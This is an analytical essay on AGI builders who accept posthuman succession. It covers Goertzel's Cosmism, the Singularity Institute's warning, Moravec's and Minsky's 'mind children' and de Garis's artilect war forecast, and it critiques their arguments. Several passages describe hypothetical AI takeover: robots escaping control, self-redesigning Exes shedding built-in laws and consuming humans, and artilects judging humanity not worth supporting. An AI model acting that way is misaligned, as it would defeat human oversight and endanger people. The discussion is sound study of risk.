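# Cosmist acceptance of posthuman succession among AGI builders

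## The warning AGI builders were answering, and two ways to reject it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and reason across most domains at least as well as a human. In the 2000s a small group of researchers took the phrase as the name of their field and set out to build such a machine. Some of them expected minds far beyond the human range, which futurist writers call posthuman, to take over humanity's leading place, and they thought people could welcome this. Succession here means that handover, whether humans merge with the new minds, live beside them or die out. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) gave the fullest statement of the view in *A Cosmist Manifesto*, which he offered as a practical philosophy for the posthuman age.

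Goertzel and his colleagues were writing in response to people they knew well, who were telling them that their work would probably kill everyone if it succeeded.

### The builders and their critics

Most AI researchers in those years worked on specific engineering problems. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe the people pursuing general AI directly as a small minority who typically used the AGI label. Goertzel founded a conference series for this minority. The first meeting took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008, and its proceedings include *The Artilect War*, a paper by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis (2008) on godlike machines and the war they might cause. When the series came to Oxford in December 2012, it and a companion event on the risks of AGI drew 111 people. According to Müller and Bostrom, the vast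 majority of the AGI participants did technical work.

Goertzel's own attempt was OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that grew out of code from his company, Novamente. In 2008, Novamente and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence both provided seed money. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation whose researchers became known for the warning. Goertzel described the arrangement in an October 2010 essay carried by the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies). While the funding lasted, he held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, though by his account he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. The relationship faded after a change of leadership, but he stayed on as an adviser and continued to speak at the Institute's Singularity Summits.

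The people who gave the warning and those who rejected it also both belonged to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) traces the organised movement to the World Transhumanist Association, which Nick Bostrom co-founded in 1998 and which later became Humanity+. Goertzel chaired Humanity+ for a time, while Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's leader, sat on its board. The two sides also shared a budget for a while, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford hosted the 2012 AGI conference.

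They also shared a good deal of philosophy. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, began a public exchange with Goertzel, published as Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. He started with views he thought they shared: involuntary death is bad, the right technology can prevent it, and humans can improve themselves by merging with technology. Both men accepted changing the human body, and they disagreed about a narrower question.

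### The warning

In Goertzel's paraphrase, the Institute held that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design was "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". It used the name Friendly AI for an AGI that would keep goals good for humans. The warning rested on the idea that a machine past a certain level might improve itself very quickly, in a hard takeoff, and that few of the goals it could end up with would be compatible with human survival. The machine could kill people without malice, as in an example Bostrom (2002) had already given in *Existential Risks*, where a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

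Goertzel said he was condensing many versions of the warning into one, and his summary deserves some caution because he opposed the warning. But he recognized that anyone who accepted it in full should stop building AGI and publishing theory about how to build it. That made the warning harder for an AGI builder to accept than the general point that powerful technology is risky, which Goertzel readily granted.

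### Three replies, and why they are easy to confuse

A builder who hears this warning and carries on may be disputing either how likely the feared outcome is or how bad it would be. In the first case, the likelihood dispute, the builder thinks the outcome is unlikely. In the second, the value dispute, the builder thinks it may well happen but would not be a disaster, or not much of one.

Another common reply, that the outcome is inevitable and opposing it is therefore pointless, does not dispute the warning. Goertzel's IEET essay makes a mild version of this claim, saying that humanity will not voluntarily halt technological progress whatever he does with his own career. De Garis, presenting the case for building, made the stronger claim that godlike machines are inevitable because humans will choose to build them. A person can believe either claim and still dread the outcome. The Future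 of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that even a great effort to halt technological progress would probably fail, yet the institute existed in large part to study how to prevent the kind of catastrophe the warning describes.

Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Let 1 stand for the loss of everything worthwhile in humanity's future and 0 for no loss at all. One builder gives replacement by machines a 1% chance and counts it a total loss. The expected loss is

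0.01 × 1.0 = 0.01.

A second builder gives replacement a 50% chance but counts it a loss of only 0.02, because she thinks the successors would carry on nearly everything worth having. Her expected loss is

0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01.

If both builders expect AGI to bring benefits worth more than 0.01, both will keep building, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them work.

Now suppose experiments show that early AGI systems tend to escape their makers' control, and both builders raise their probability of replacement to 60%. The first builder's expected loss rises from 0.01 to 0.6, and he presumably stops. The second builder's rises only from 0.01 to 0.012, which gives her no reason to change course. Suppose instead that a philosopher persuades both builders that the successors would have no inner life and that their world would be worth nothing. The second builder must now count replacement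 as a loss of 1.0, so her expected loss rises to 0.5. The first builder already counted it that way, so his expected loss stays at 0.01.

The inevitability claim needs a slightly different sum, because it concerns the difference that one person's choice makes:

(chance if I build − chance if I do not) × loss.

A third builder may think that replacement would be a total loss and has a 50% chance of happening whether or not he builds. The expected loss from his building is then (0.50 − 0.50) × 1.0 = 0, so he can accept the whole warning and keep building. His position is fragile, because if his staying out would lower the chance by just two percentage points, the expected loss is 0.02, twice what either of the others expects. Evidence that other builders might stop, or that his own project speeds things up, should move him more than arguments about machine minds.

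Real people can combine the two disputes. Someone who gives replacement a 10% chance and counts it as a loss of 0.1 also arrives at an expected loss of 0.01. But the second builder's calculation uses her own values, and a neighbour who accepts her probability but regards replacement as the loss of everything faces an expected loss of 0.5 from her project. I do not think better forecasting could settle their disagreement, since they already agree on the probability.

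### Four outcomes under one word

Succession can mean at least four different things, and a person may welcome one and be horrified by another. The example leaves out these differences by describing replacement as a single event.

In voluntary transformation, people choose to become posthuman by adding machine parts to their brains or by uploading, moving their minds from brains to computers. Near the front of his book, Goertzel lists ten convictions adapted from the futurist Giulio Prisco, and the list opens with this outcome. Humans merge with technology, and some remain human with many more options while others grow into intelligences far beyond the human domain. If everyone chose to change, the biological species would end without anyone dying.

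Coexistence under superior minds is different, because humans stay as they are but lose their position as the most capable minds. They might live very well. Goertzel wrote in the IEET essay that he wanted the old-fashioned human race to continue for anyone who preferred it, and that nobody should be forced to transcend. The weak point is control, because humans would depend on the lasting goodwill of the more capable minds.

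Humanity could also die out gradually, without any killing, if fewer and fewer people had children or if fewer of those children chose to stay human. Farman describes a strand of transhumanist thought in which conscious machines eventually make fleshy humans obsolete. The word "obsolete" does not specify how the last humans would disappear or whether they would mind.

Machines could also kill humans, either intentionally or as a side effect, as with Bostrom's calculating device. The Singularity Institute warned of an involuntary end, which includes killing and arguably a dying out that nobody chose, but not voluntary transformation. Writing warmly about merging with machines therefore does not by itself answer the warning.

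### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The researchers who worried most about extinction did not define existential risk in a way that ruled out succession. Bostrom's definition does not mention the human species. It covers any risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or could "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

If the last human died and posthuman minds built on Earth went on to flourish among the stars, humanity would be extinct, but neither half of the definition would apply. Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived, since the machines are an instance of it, and its potential would be intact, since they would be flourishing. The Future of Humanity Institute likewise said in its answers to common questions that humans replacing themselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though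 it might be one if the new beings had far worse lives than ours. Bostrom later gave a reason, in a passage quoted in the forum post *are existential risks just about humanity*, which is that nothing guarantees that the boundaries of a biological species match the boundaries of what we have reason to value.

His four classes of disaster go further in this direction. A bang is the sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. A shriek is a posthuman future limited to a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable, and a whimper is a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses almost everything we value. Under this scheme, a world of contented humans who never become posthuman is a crunch, and therefore an existential catastrophe.

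Bostrom lists the badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, but a machine that had consumed the solar system would itself be an intelligence from Earth, and it would still be running. Calling this an extinction assumes that the machine does not count as life of the relevant kind, and calling it a loss of potential assumes that what the machine does is worth very little. Either classification depends on a judgement about the successor's value. The IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* also points to a second definition in Bostrom's paper, on which humankind as a whole is in peril, and notes that many people use the term simply for threats to our species. Goertzel used it this way when he agreed with Bostrom that AGI was a potential existential risk, explaining that it could, at worst, wipe out humanity entirely.

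A future can also fall outside the definition and still be monstrous, as it would if machines killed every living person and then built a splendid civilisation. Bostrom considered the idea that a desirable posthuman world should include as many as possible of the people now alive, which might make that civilisation a shriek, but he left the question unresolved.

### Where the word Cosmism comes from

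Goertzel's book traces the term to Russian Cosmists of the mid-1800s. But the historian Asif Siddiqi writes in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (2016) that Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), the Moscow librarian usually named as the founder, never used the word. "Russian Cosmism" began to circulate around 1970, and later Soviet philosophers grouped several rather separate thinkers under it.

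Fedorov taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect everyone who had ever died, travelling into space to recover their scattered particles. His goal of bringing every human back makes him an unlikely precursor to the acceptance of posthuman succession. The rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who died in 1935, came closer to that view. He hoped that humans would leave Earth and perfect themselves, eventually becoming a kind of immortal energy, and that "defective" organisms would be left behind or destroyed. In a piece he finished in 1918, he extended this to the extinction of what he called the lowest races.

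Goertzel and de Garis, the two AGI researchers who revived the word "Cosmism", used it differently. Goertzel meant a practical philosophy of joy, growth and choice for all minds. De Garis meant the political position in favour of building artilects, his word for machines vastly more intelligent than humans. Goertzel thought the two uses generally harmonious, but they differ when human survival is at stake. Someone who holds Goertzel's philosophy can insist that people who want to stay human must be able to, whereas de Garis's Cosmists are prepared to build artilects despite the risk that no humans will survive.

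A quotation in which an AGI builder seems relaxed about the end of humanity is therefore hard to interpret on its own. It helps to know what outcome the builder is describing, how likely the builder thinks it is, whether the builder thinks it would be bad, and whether the builder would build AGI anyway. The last answer is often the easiest to find, but it would not distinguish between the two builders who both arrived at 0.01.

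## Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky on robots as humanity's children

More than twenty years before *A Cosmist Manifesto*, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that machines would displace humanity and that people should be pleased about it. Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, set out this view in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). According to Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019), his work and Ray Kurzweil's popular versions of it set the main direction for a school of thought about machines and human destiny. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, adopted Moravec's phrase "mind-children" in 1994 but described a gentler future.

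### How the machines get ahead

In *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run about 10 trillion instructions per second to match the human brain. He began with the retina, whose million output fibres each carry about ten results a second. A computer needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so matching the retina took about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach 10 trillion instructions per second in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The compromise was a guess, but at that rate a thousandfold error would move the date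 by only twenty years.

Moravec expected robots to develop mental abilities in roughly the order that animals had. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he described four generations of robots, about a decade apart. The first follows fixed programs. The second learns from internal pain and pleasure signals, so a robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef gradually switches to the other hand. The third rehearses its tasks in a simulated kitchen before it starts cooking. The fourth, which he expected between 2030 and 2040, can also reason, and he thought machines could then do every essential job without people.

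Moravec thought intelligent robots would inherit the future because humans have two kinds of heredity, DNA and culture. Culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, lately, machines. He reckoned that it already held far more information than human DNA, but it had always needed human bodies to carry it. He thought intelligent robots could carry it without them. In *Mind Children* he called this a genetic takeover, after which "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

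The same reasoning led Moravec to call the machines descendants. They would grow up among people and learn human skills, goals and values, which made them "children of our minds", as he put it in *Robot* (1999).

### What becomes of the people

In Moravec's 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, which shares its title with a chapter of *Robot*, humans at first retire. Robot companies do all the productive work, voters tax the companies, and everyone draws a pension from birth. The companies have laws built into their minds, modeled on Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, and law-abiding companies police the others. Humans who want to grow far beyond human limits must give up their legal standing and leave Earth with a severance payment. Moravec calls these emigrants Exes, and he uses the same name for the space divisions of failed robot companies.

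The retirement looks much less secure once there are Exes. They are out of reach of human voters and redesign themselves, and the built-in laws stop constraining them. They also compete, and their neighbours are likely to eat any that fall behind and reuse their matter and energy. Moravec remarks that this may be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on Earth. He was blunter in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview with the writer Charles Platt for *Wired*, where he said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," and added that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

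Moravec offered the consolation that the machines would take an interest in their ancestors and could re-create human civilisation down to the atom. A draft chapter printed with Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* describes an expanding machine intelligence that memorises whatever it consumes, including whole biospheres, whose inhabitants carry on as simulations without noticing the change. Whether those inhabitants have survived depends on what a person is, and Moravec had a definite view on that.

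### Moving a mind out of a brain

In his uploading procedure, the patient is conscious with an open skull, and a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of brain with a hand that carries microscopic instruments. The surgeon then writes a program that models how that layer behaves. The program runs on a nearby computer with the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

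The patient then gets a button that makes electrodes override the layer's own signals with the program's, so that a simulation briefly does the work of that part of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells and moves down to the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a new one. The patient's train of thought is unbroken until a brief darkness during the final switch.

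The button is less reassuring than it looks, because the patient would report no difference even if some experience had gone missing. The rest of the brain, including whatever produces the patient's report, receives the same signals either way.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec responds to the objection that the procedure kills the patient and creates an impostor. He says this objection rests on body identity, the view that a person is the particular stuff of a body. He prefers pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. On this view, anything that preserves the process preserves the person. He compares a person to a sentence, which is the same message in every book that contains it and lasts until the last copy is gone.

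Duplicates are the hard case for Moravec's view of identity. Suppose a machine scans a traveller, takes the body apart and sends the pattern to two receivers, each of which builds a perfect copy. Moravec says that both copies are the traveller, and that destroying one immediately would not end anyone's life. After a year apart, he says, they would be two people, and killing either would be murder. Someone who knows that a perfect copy of them exists may still not want to be killed. Moravec attributes this reluctance to an instinct left over from our "one-copy past". That would explain why people felt reluctant even if his view were correct, but it isn't a reason to accept the view.

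Uploading also assumes that running the right program is enough for consciousness. In *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, a review of *Robot*, Holt (1998) raised the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that a waterfall's changing states, suitably interpreted, count as running any program you like. Waterfalls would then be conscious. A defender of uploading could answer that a waterfall has the wrong causal structure, because disturbing one part of it would not change the other parts in the way the program requires. Moravec instead accepted the conclusion, for rocks as well as waterfalls. Holt wondered why anyone would bother turning the universe into mind if it is mind already. This is a difficulty for Moravec, who looked forward to a civilisation "converting nonlife into mind".

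If pattern identity is right, people alive during the changeover can join the successors by uploading themselves. Otherwise, uploading kills them and leaves very good copies, and the only justification left for the result is the comparison of robots to children.

### Minsky's single population

*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), an essay for *Scientific American*, began with the failings of the human body. Medicine had raised the average lifespan, but the maximum still seemed to be about 115 years. Memory also seemed limited, since people in experiments reviewed by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research stored no more than about two bits a second. At that rate, a person who learned for twelve hours a day over a century would store roughly three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold.

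Minsky proposed replacing worn-out organs, then attaching accessories to the brain, and eventually replacing every part of the brain. He thought engineers could do this without copying every detail, because a replacement part only has to reproduce the old part's important effects on its neighbours. He acknowledged that people would be turning themselves into machines. He asked whether machines would then replace us, and answered that it made little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them".

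Moravec imagines a future with two populations, one of which may consume the other, while Minsky imagines a single population that changes. Minsky's future is easier to welcome, but it does less to address worries about machines that people build separately from themselves. He says little about those who would refuse the change, except that most people will be afraid of it.

Minsky also expected newly designed minds, some of them thinking a million times faster than ours, and he asked how many there should be, what they should know and "who should decide their attributes". He left these questions open. Moravec thought competition would eventually settle them, whatever the designers wanted.

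### The argument from parents and children

Both men called the machines our children, and Moravec used the comparison to reject the word "extinction". He told Platt that robots "won't mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children" means the extinction of the adults before it. Larry Page and Richard Sutton later made similar comparisons. Neither Moravec nor Minsky wrote the argument out in steps, but it seems to go like this:

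1. We accept that our children will replace us.
2. What makes this acceptable is that they carry on our culture and our mental life, whatever happens to our genes.
3. Machines could carry on both.
4. So we should accept that machines will replace us.

The first premise conflates being succeeded with dying. Parents generally accept that their children will take over their work and their place in the world, but their children don't kill them. Parents would grow old and die anyway, and the generations usually overlap for decades, when the children may look after them. A machine that takes the planet's matter for its own purposes kills the people living there.

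Moravec and Minsky also could not easily accept death as part of humanity's succession by robots, since both hoped to escape it. When Minsky informally polled audiences, at least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, and it worried him that so many people were resigned to dying.

Moravec's best answer is that succession need not kill anyone. The robots could support a retired humanity, as grown children might, while anyone who wanted to keep up could upload. In that case, the comparison with children would hold up fairly well. But he expected the people who remained to face a takeover, and even a painless takeover is very different from being outlived. He could add, as he did to Platt, that robots are much more likely than biological children to resurrect us. That reply assumes that pattern identity is true and that the robots would choose to resurrect us.

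Adoption supports the second premise, because parents can regard an adopted child as fully their heir. But carrying on a culture is not enough to make replacement acceptable. Suppose an invading army killed a whole people, then learned their language, read their books and kept up their festivals. The culture would have survived, but nobody would call the invaders the victims' children. A defender can reply that the invasion is wrong because of the killing, regardless of genes, since it would be just as bad if the invaders were the victims' cousins. That seems right, but the premise then holds only if the handover is peaceful.

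One problem with the third premise is that children receive much that nobody teaches them. They are born with capacities for fear, affection and boredom much like their parents', and they already have those feelings when they learn their culture. Bryson and Kime recall in *Just Another Artifact* that Moravec and Minsky both took part in a 1995 workshop at Tufts University, where the group discussed how machines in charge of all critical decisions would inevitably decide that humanity was not worth supporting. A grown child could reach the same conclusion about a parent, but affection usually prevents it.

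Moravec replies that engineers can install the feelings. A household robot would love its owner because someone had programmed it to, and the pain and pleasure signals in his second generation of robots show roughly how. This is a reasonable answer for machines that people still design, but not for Exes that redesign themselves. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expects Exes to stay fairly decent because a good reputation is valuable among immortals with long memories. That gives them much less reason to be good to humans, who would have little to trade, than to one another.

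He also gave a more radical reply in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, writing that it "makes no ultimate difference" whether machines carry our heritage forward alone or together with uploaded humans, because competition would eventually shape both into the same thing. On that view, machines are no worse as heirs than anyone else. But it also means that nobody can hope to pass on much, which leaves little of the inheritance that was supposed to make replacement acceptable. Some critics go further and deny that machines would inherit anything of value.

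Even if all the premises held, they would show only that a person may reasonably accept being replaced, not that the person may arrange it for everyone else. When Platt asked about people who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec said they would "get used to it", and that the market would leave everyone free to buy a housecleaning robot or not. But someone who never buys one still lives on the planet that the machines later want.

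The comparison with parenthood offers a better answer. Couples have children without asking the world's permission, and no generation votes on whether another will follow it. People could do very little if every act that shaped the future needed the consent of everyone alive. But an ordinary birth exposes strangers to very little danger, and people expect a say over activities that might kill them. Moravec's rule banishing Exes from Earth would give them some protection, but he admitted to Platt that his system of laws for robot companies was unstable and that everything would depend on how people set it up.

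### Where this leaves the two men

Moravec described a period of coexistence, with uploading for those who wanted it, and then the disappearance of biological humanity. He put the probability of his projection at 50 percent or more. He did not think the outcome was bad, and he kept building robots. He told Platt, "I don't consider it a demise," and asked whether anyone really wanted more millennia of the "same old human soap opera".

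Moravec also made the inevitability claim, comparing people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. That is hard to square with *Mind Children*, where he urged readers to use their foresight to guide evolution. But he hardly needed inevitability as an excuse, because he thought pushing in this direction was the best use of his time. His disagreement with the later warning is an unusually clear dispute about values, though it also depends on some predictions. Someone who shared his values but doubted the painless takeover or the resurrection could count the loss as far larger.

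Minsky expected people to turn themselves into machines. He gave no odds, but he wrote as though the change was coming, and he wanted it. He expressed no doubt about whether to build the new minds. He did say we must ensure that the long work of evolution does not end in "meaningless waste", so he evidently thought things could go wrong. Nothing in his essay suggests he would have welcomed machines that killed everyone, but he did not explain why the new minds wouldn't do that.

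## Hugo de Garis and the war over building artilects

Moravec thought the machines would take over painlessly, but Hugo de Garis worked on building them even though he thought the attempt would probably start a war that killed billions of people. When he published this forecast in the proceedings of the first AGI conference in 2008, he was starting the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, with 3 million yuan and four years to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 small neural networks.

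The idea was almost twenty years old by then, going back to de Garis's 1989 essay *Moral Dilemmas Concerning the Ultra Intelligent Machine*. Readers sent him letters about the essay once it was on his website, and he answered some of them in a 2001 draft of his book *The Artilect War*. The book came out in 2005, and the conference paper is a short version of it. The draft divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop them. It treats people who want to become artilects themselves as a kind of Cosmist, partly to keep the story simple. By 2008 de Garis had put them in a separate camp, the Cyborgs.

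De Garis tried to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects. Singer replied that he wasn't sure where to place de Garis between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

### How fast an artilect could be

De Garis starts with the brain. It has about 10¹¹ neurons, each neuron connects to about 10⁴ others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second. That gives

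10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits a second.

He then assumes that Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every year or two, continues until engineers can store one bit on a single atom, in about 2020. An object that fits in the hand has roughly 10²⁴ atoms, and each atom could switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so the object could process

10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ bits a second.

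He rounds this up to 10⁴⁰, which makes the hand-held device 10²⁴ times as fast as a brain. He puts an asteroid-sized artilect at 10⁵² bits a second, or 10³⁶ times as fast as a brain. The asteroid figure is very loose. In the 2001 draft, de Garis assumed a machine of 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ atoms and arrived at 10⁵⁵ to 10⁶⁵ bits a second.

He recognised that such a machine could not work like an ordinary computer. Ordinary computers erase information as they run, and erasing each bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Erasing 10⁴⁰ bits a second would release about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts from something the size of an apple, well over a hundred times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth. He therefore relies on reversible computing, which preserves information and could in principle avoid this heat.

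He also thought quantum computing meant his figures were far too low, because a register of N quantum bits can hold a blend of 2ᴺ states. But measuring the register yields only N bits, and physicists know of very large speed-ups only for certain kinds of problems.

Even if every figure were right, a machine can switch very fast without doing anything intelligent. De Garis grants this, and says the best supercomputers of 2008 were far from intelligent by human standards, though they already switched close to 10¹⁶ bits a second. What the switching computes matters a great deal. A chess program that checks every possible line of play has about 35 moves to consider at each turn, so a machine 10²⁴ times as fast could look only 15 or 16 turns further ahead, counting both players' turns. A good method for ignoring bad moves might easily improve the program more than that extra speed would.

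De Garis expects neuroscience to supply the missing methods. He argues that building an intelligent brain must be possible because nature does it from a fertilised egg, and he predicts that molecule-sized robots will one day trace the brain's circuits for engineers to copy. This is a reasonable argument that machines could be as intelligent as humans, but it doesn't show that their intelligence would then keep rising in step with their speed, which his case for godlike artilects requires. Some of his forecast has also failed already. Computers did not store a bit on every atom by 2020, and engineers eventually got machines to converse well by training them on enormous amounts of text, with fairly little help from brain science.

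### Why anyone would be a Cosmist

De Garis gives the Cosmists six arguments, but only some of them are reasons to want artilects.

De Garis finds the "big picture" argument for Cosmism the strongest. Humans live for about eighty years on a planet that circles one of 200 billion stars in one of billions of galaxies, and he finds human concerns petty by comparison. Artilects could live forever, travel through the cosmos and understand things that we can't. He also thinks Cosmism could serve as a religion for scientists, who feel religious longings but can't believe in miracles. And he thinks artilects would be gods, or close to it, and that building them would be magnificent.

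He defends these claims about value with a story. An alien visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the DNA of every bacterium so that multicelled life can never evolve. There will never be plants, animals or Beethoven's Ninth. Most people would consider this a great loss, even though multicelled creatures have eaten an enormous number of bacteria. De Garis thinks refusing to build artilects would be the same kind of loss. We can't say what the artilects' equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth would be, because we are too stupid to recognise it.

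The story gives some reason to doubt that evolution should stop with us. But bacteria are still plentiful, and eating them doesn't wrong anyone because they have no hopes for themselves or their offspring. We also consider the alien's interference a loss because we know Beethoven's Ninth and care about it. De Garis asks people to risk extinction for works that, by his own account, they could never appreciate.

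De Garis also appeals to the size of the universe, arguing that humanity's disappearance wouldn't matter on that scale, but neither would an asteroid-sized machine's. He needs another standard by which artilects matter more than we do, and the one he uses seems to be processing speed. His Cosmists value one artilect as much as a trillion trillion human beings, and that number, 10²⁴, is also the ratio of the hand-held device's processing speed to a human brain's.

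Anyone who accepts this exchange rate can more or less ignore the danger. Suppose that a project would certainly kill ten billion people (10¹⁰) and had only one chance in 100 trillion (10⁻¹⁴) of producing a single artilect. The expected gain, counted in human lives, would be

10⁻¹⁴ × 10²⁴ = 10¹⁰,

so the project would already break even. But nothing about switching speed supports the exchange rate. We don't usually believe that someone who thinks twice as fast is worth two people.

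The other three arguments are predictions that people will build artilects whether or not they should. Humans are curious and like a challenge, so they will build artilects for the same reason Hillary climbed Everest. Smart household robots and talking computers will become the world's largest industry, and too many jobs and fortunes will depend on it for anyone to shut it down. The United States and China will each keep making smarter weapons for fear that the other will get ahead.

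De Garis calls the economic and military arguments "passive" because they will have their effect even if no Cosmist makes them. He classes the argument from human striving as "active". It includes one claim about value, that a rich and bored humanity will need a worthy goal, but it is mostly a prediction about human nature. A Terran could believe all three predictions and simply be more frightened. The predictions also fit badly with his own account of what happens next, in which probably every country ends up opposing artilects.

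### Why the Terrans would fight

The main Terran argument is that artilects might come to see humans as pests and could easily wipe us out, even without hating us. People swat mosquitoes without thinking about how remarkable a mosquito is, and de Garis sees no way to be sure that artilects would treat us any better. He says they may respect us as their parents, but that nobody could be certain of it.

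His own engineering method makes the worry more specific. In what he calls evolutionary engineering, a computer generates many random neural networks, scores each one on a task, copies the best with small random changes and repeats the cycle. The engineer only needs the scores, so the networks can become more complicated than anything a person could design. In 2001 he had a machine that could evolve a network of up to about 1,000 artificial neurons in a few seconds, and he usually didn't bother to find out how the results worked. He expects engineers to need this method for artilects, which would then go on evolving parts of themselves. Nobody could predict from an artilect's structure how it would behave toward people.

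Cosmists might offer to test the early artilects in the factory. Terrans would answer that a machine with human intelligence or more could be dangerous during the test itself, and de Garis thinks the Cosmists would find this very hard to refute. He also thinks it naive to hope that something like Asimov's laws could keep artilects friendly. The Terran argument doesn't depend on artilects being built by evolution. Engineers now mostly train neural networks by methods other than random mutation, but they still reward good performance without knowing in much detail how a network achieves it.

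Terrans would also be horrified at the thought of their children becoming something alien, and they would resent Cosmists for risking other people's lives. A Cosmist colony in deep space wouldn't reassure them, since the artilects could come back. In the 2008 paper, de Garis adds that the Terrans can't wait until artilects exist, because humans would lose any fight with them. The Terrans would therefore have to strike first and kill millions of Cosmists to save billions of people.

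This last step is hard to justify even on Terran assumptions. The Terrans object to the Cosmists' gamble because nobody can calculate the risk, yet they commit mass murder to avoid that same risk. A ban with inspections seems the obvious thing to try first, and they do try it in the longer story in the 2001 draft.

### Why becoming an artilect doesn't help

The Cyborgs hope to escape the conflict by adding artilect parts to their own brains. Their plan resembles Minsky's idea of a single population that gradually changes, but de Garis thinks his calculations rule it out. He estimates that a few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry would process about 10³⁹ bits a second, so the original brain would contribute only about one part in 10²³ of the total. He imagines a mother who adds a piece of circuitry the size of a grain of sugar to her newborn's brain. He says she has in effect killed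 the baby, because almost none of its thinking is human any more, even though it looks the same.

De Garis applied the same reasoning to himself. If he became an asteroid-sized artilect, the new mind would swamp the old one, so he might as well build an artilect from scratch and think of it as his child. A Cyborg could reply that people also change enormously between infancy and adulthood, and that someone who added capacity slowly enough might stay the same person. That seems possible, but it wouldn't calm the Terrans, who would face equally powerful minds whether or not those minds were once human. De Garis also points out that the Cyborg plan prevents a conflict only if everyone upgrades at the same rate, and he is surely right that they wouldn't.

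### From household robots to billions of deaths

In the 2001 draft, the conflict begins with household robots that get smarter every year. Their owners notice that the robots are getting closer to human intelligence and begin to ask how smart machines should get. Then perhaps a robot poisons its owners, or robot soldiers get out of control, and the public demands a limit on machine intelligence. Countries that depend on the robot industry resist for a while but eventually accept a limit too.

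The Cosmists lose their jobs and go underground, and some Terrans try to assassinate them. A few hundred Cosmists set up a colony on an asteroid, posing as a mining company or perhaps a religious order, and work on artilects. They also develop weapons to deter an attack from Earth. When the Terrans find out, the two sides threaten each other with annihilation and eventually go to war. De Garis offers this only as an example of what might happen. In his shorter 2008 version, the Terrans seize a world government and begin a purge, and the Cosmists, who expected the purge, fight back.

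De Garis gets his estimate of billions of deaths, or "gigadeath", from a graph. He puts the dead at 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and then extends the trend to the late 21st century. His arithmetic is roughly right, since if deaths rose 75-fold between about 1810 and the 1940s, another 75-fold rise over the same length of time would mean more than 5 billion dead in a war in the 2070s. But three wars are very weak evidence of a trend. He leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed about 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

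De Garis's war scenario also depends on artilects developing slowly. One reader of his essays wrote to him that electronic brains might improve too fast for anyone to form factions, let alone fight. De Garis agreed that if only a few years separated the first signs of real machine intelligence from explosive growth, there would be no artilect debate and no war between Cosmists and Terrans. He expected decades, because the brain is so complicated. He therefore doubted that a hard takeoff, the possibility on which the Singularity Institute based its warning, would come within the next fifty years or so. He still predicted a catastrophe, because in his scenario people could do most of the killing themselves, even if the artilects would have turned out to be harmless.

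### The audience votes

De Garis usually ended his talks by asking listeners to vote on whether they personally felt that "humanity should build artilects, these godlike massively intelligent machines", given the risk that very advanced ones might choose to exterminate humans. The vote usually split around 50/50, and otherwise about 60/40 or 40/60.

This surprised him, as he had expected about 10 percent to vote Cosmist. In the 2001 draft, de Garis says he first suspected that people were voting almost at random because the ideas were so new to them. He then changed his talks to emphasize the horrors of the war and the strength of the Terran case, but the votes stayed near the middle. He concluded that the question divides people within themselves, and some listeners told him they felt as torn as he did.

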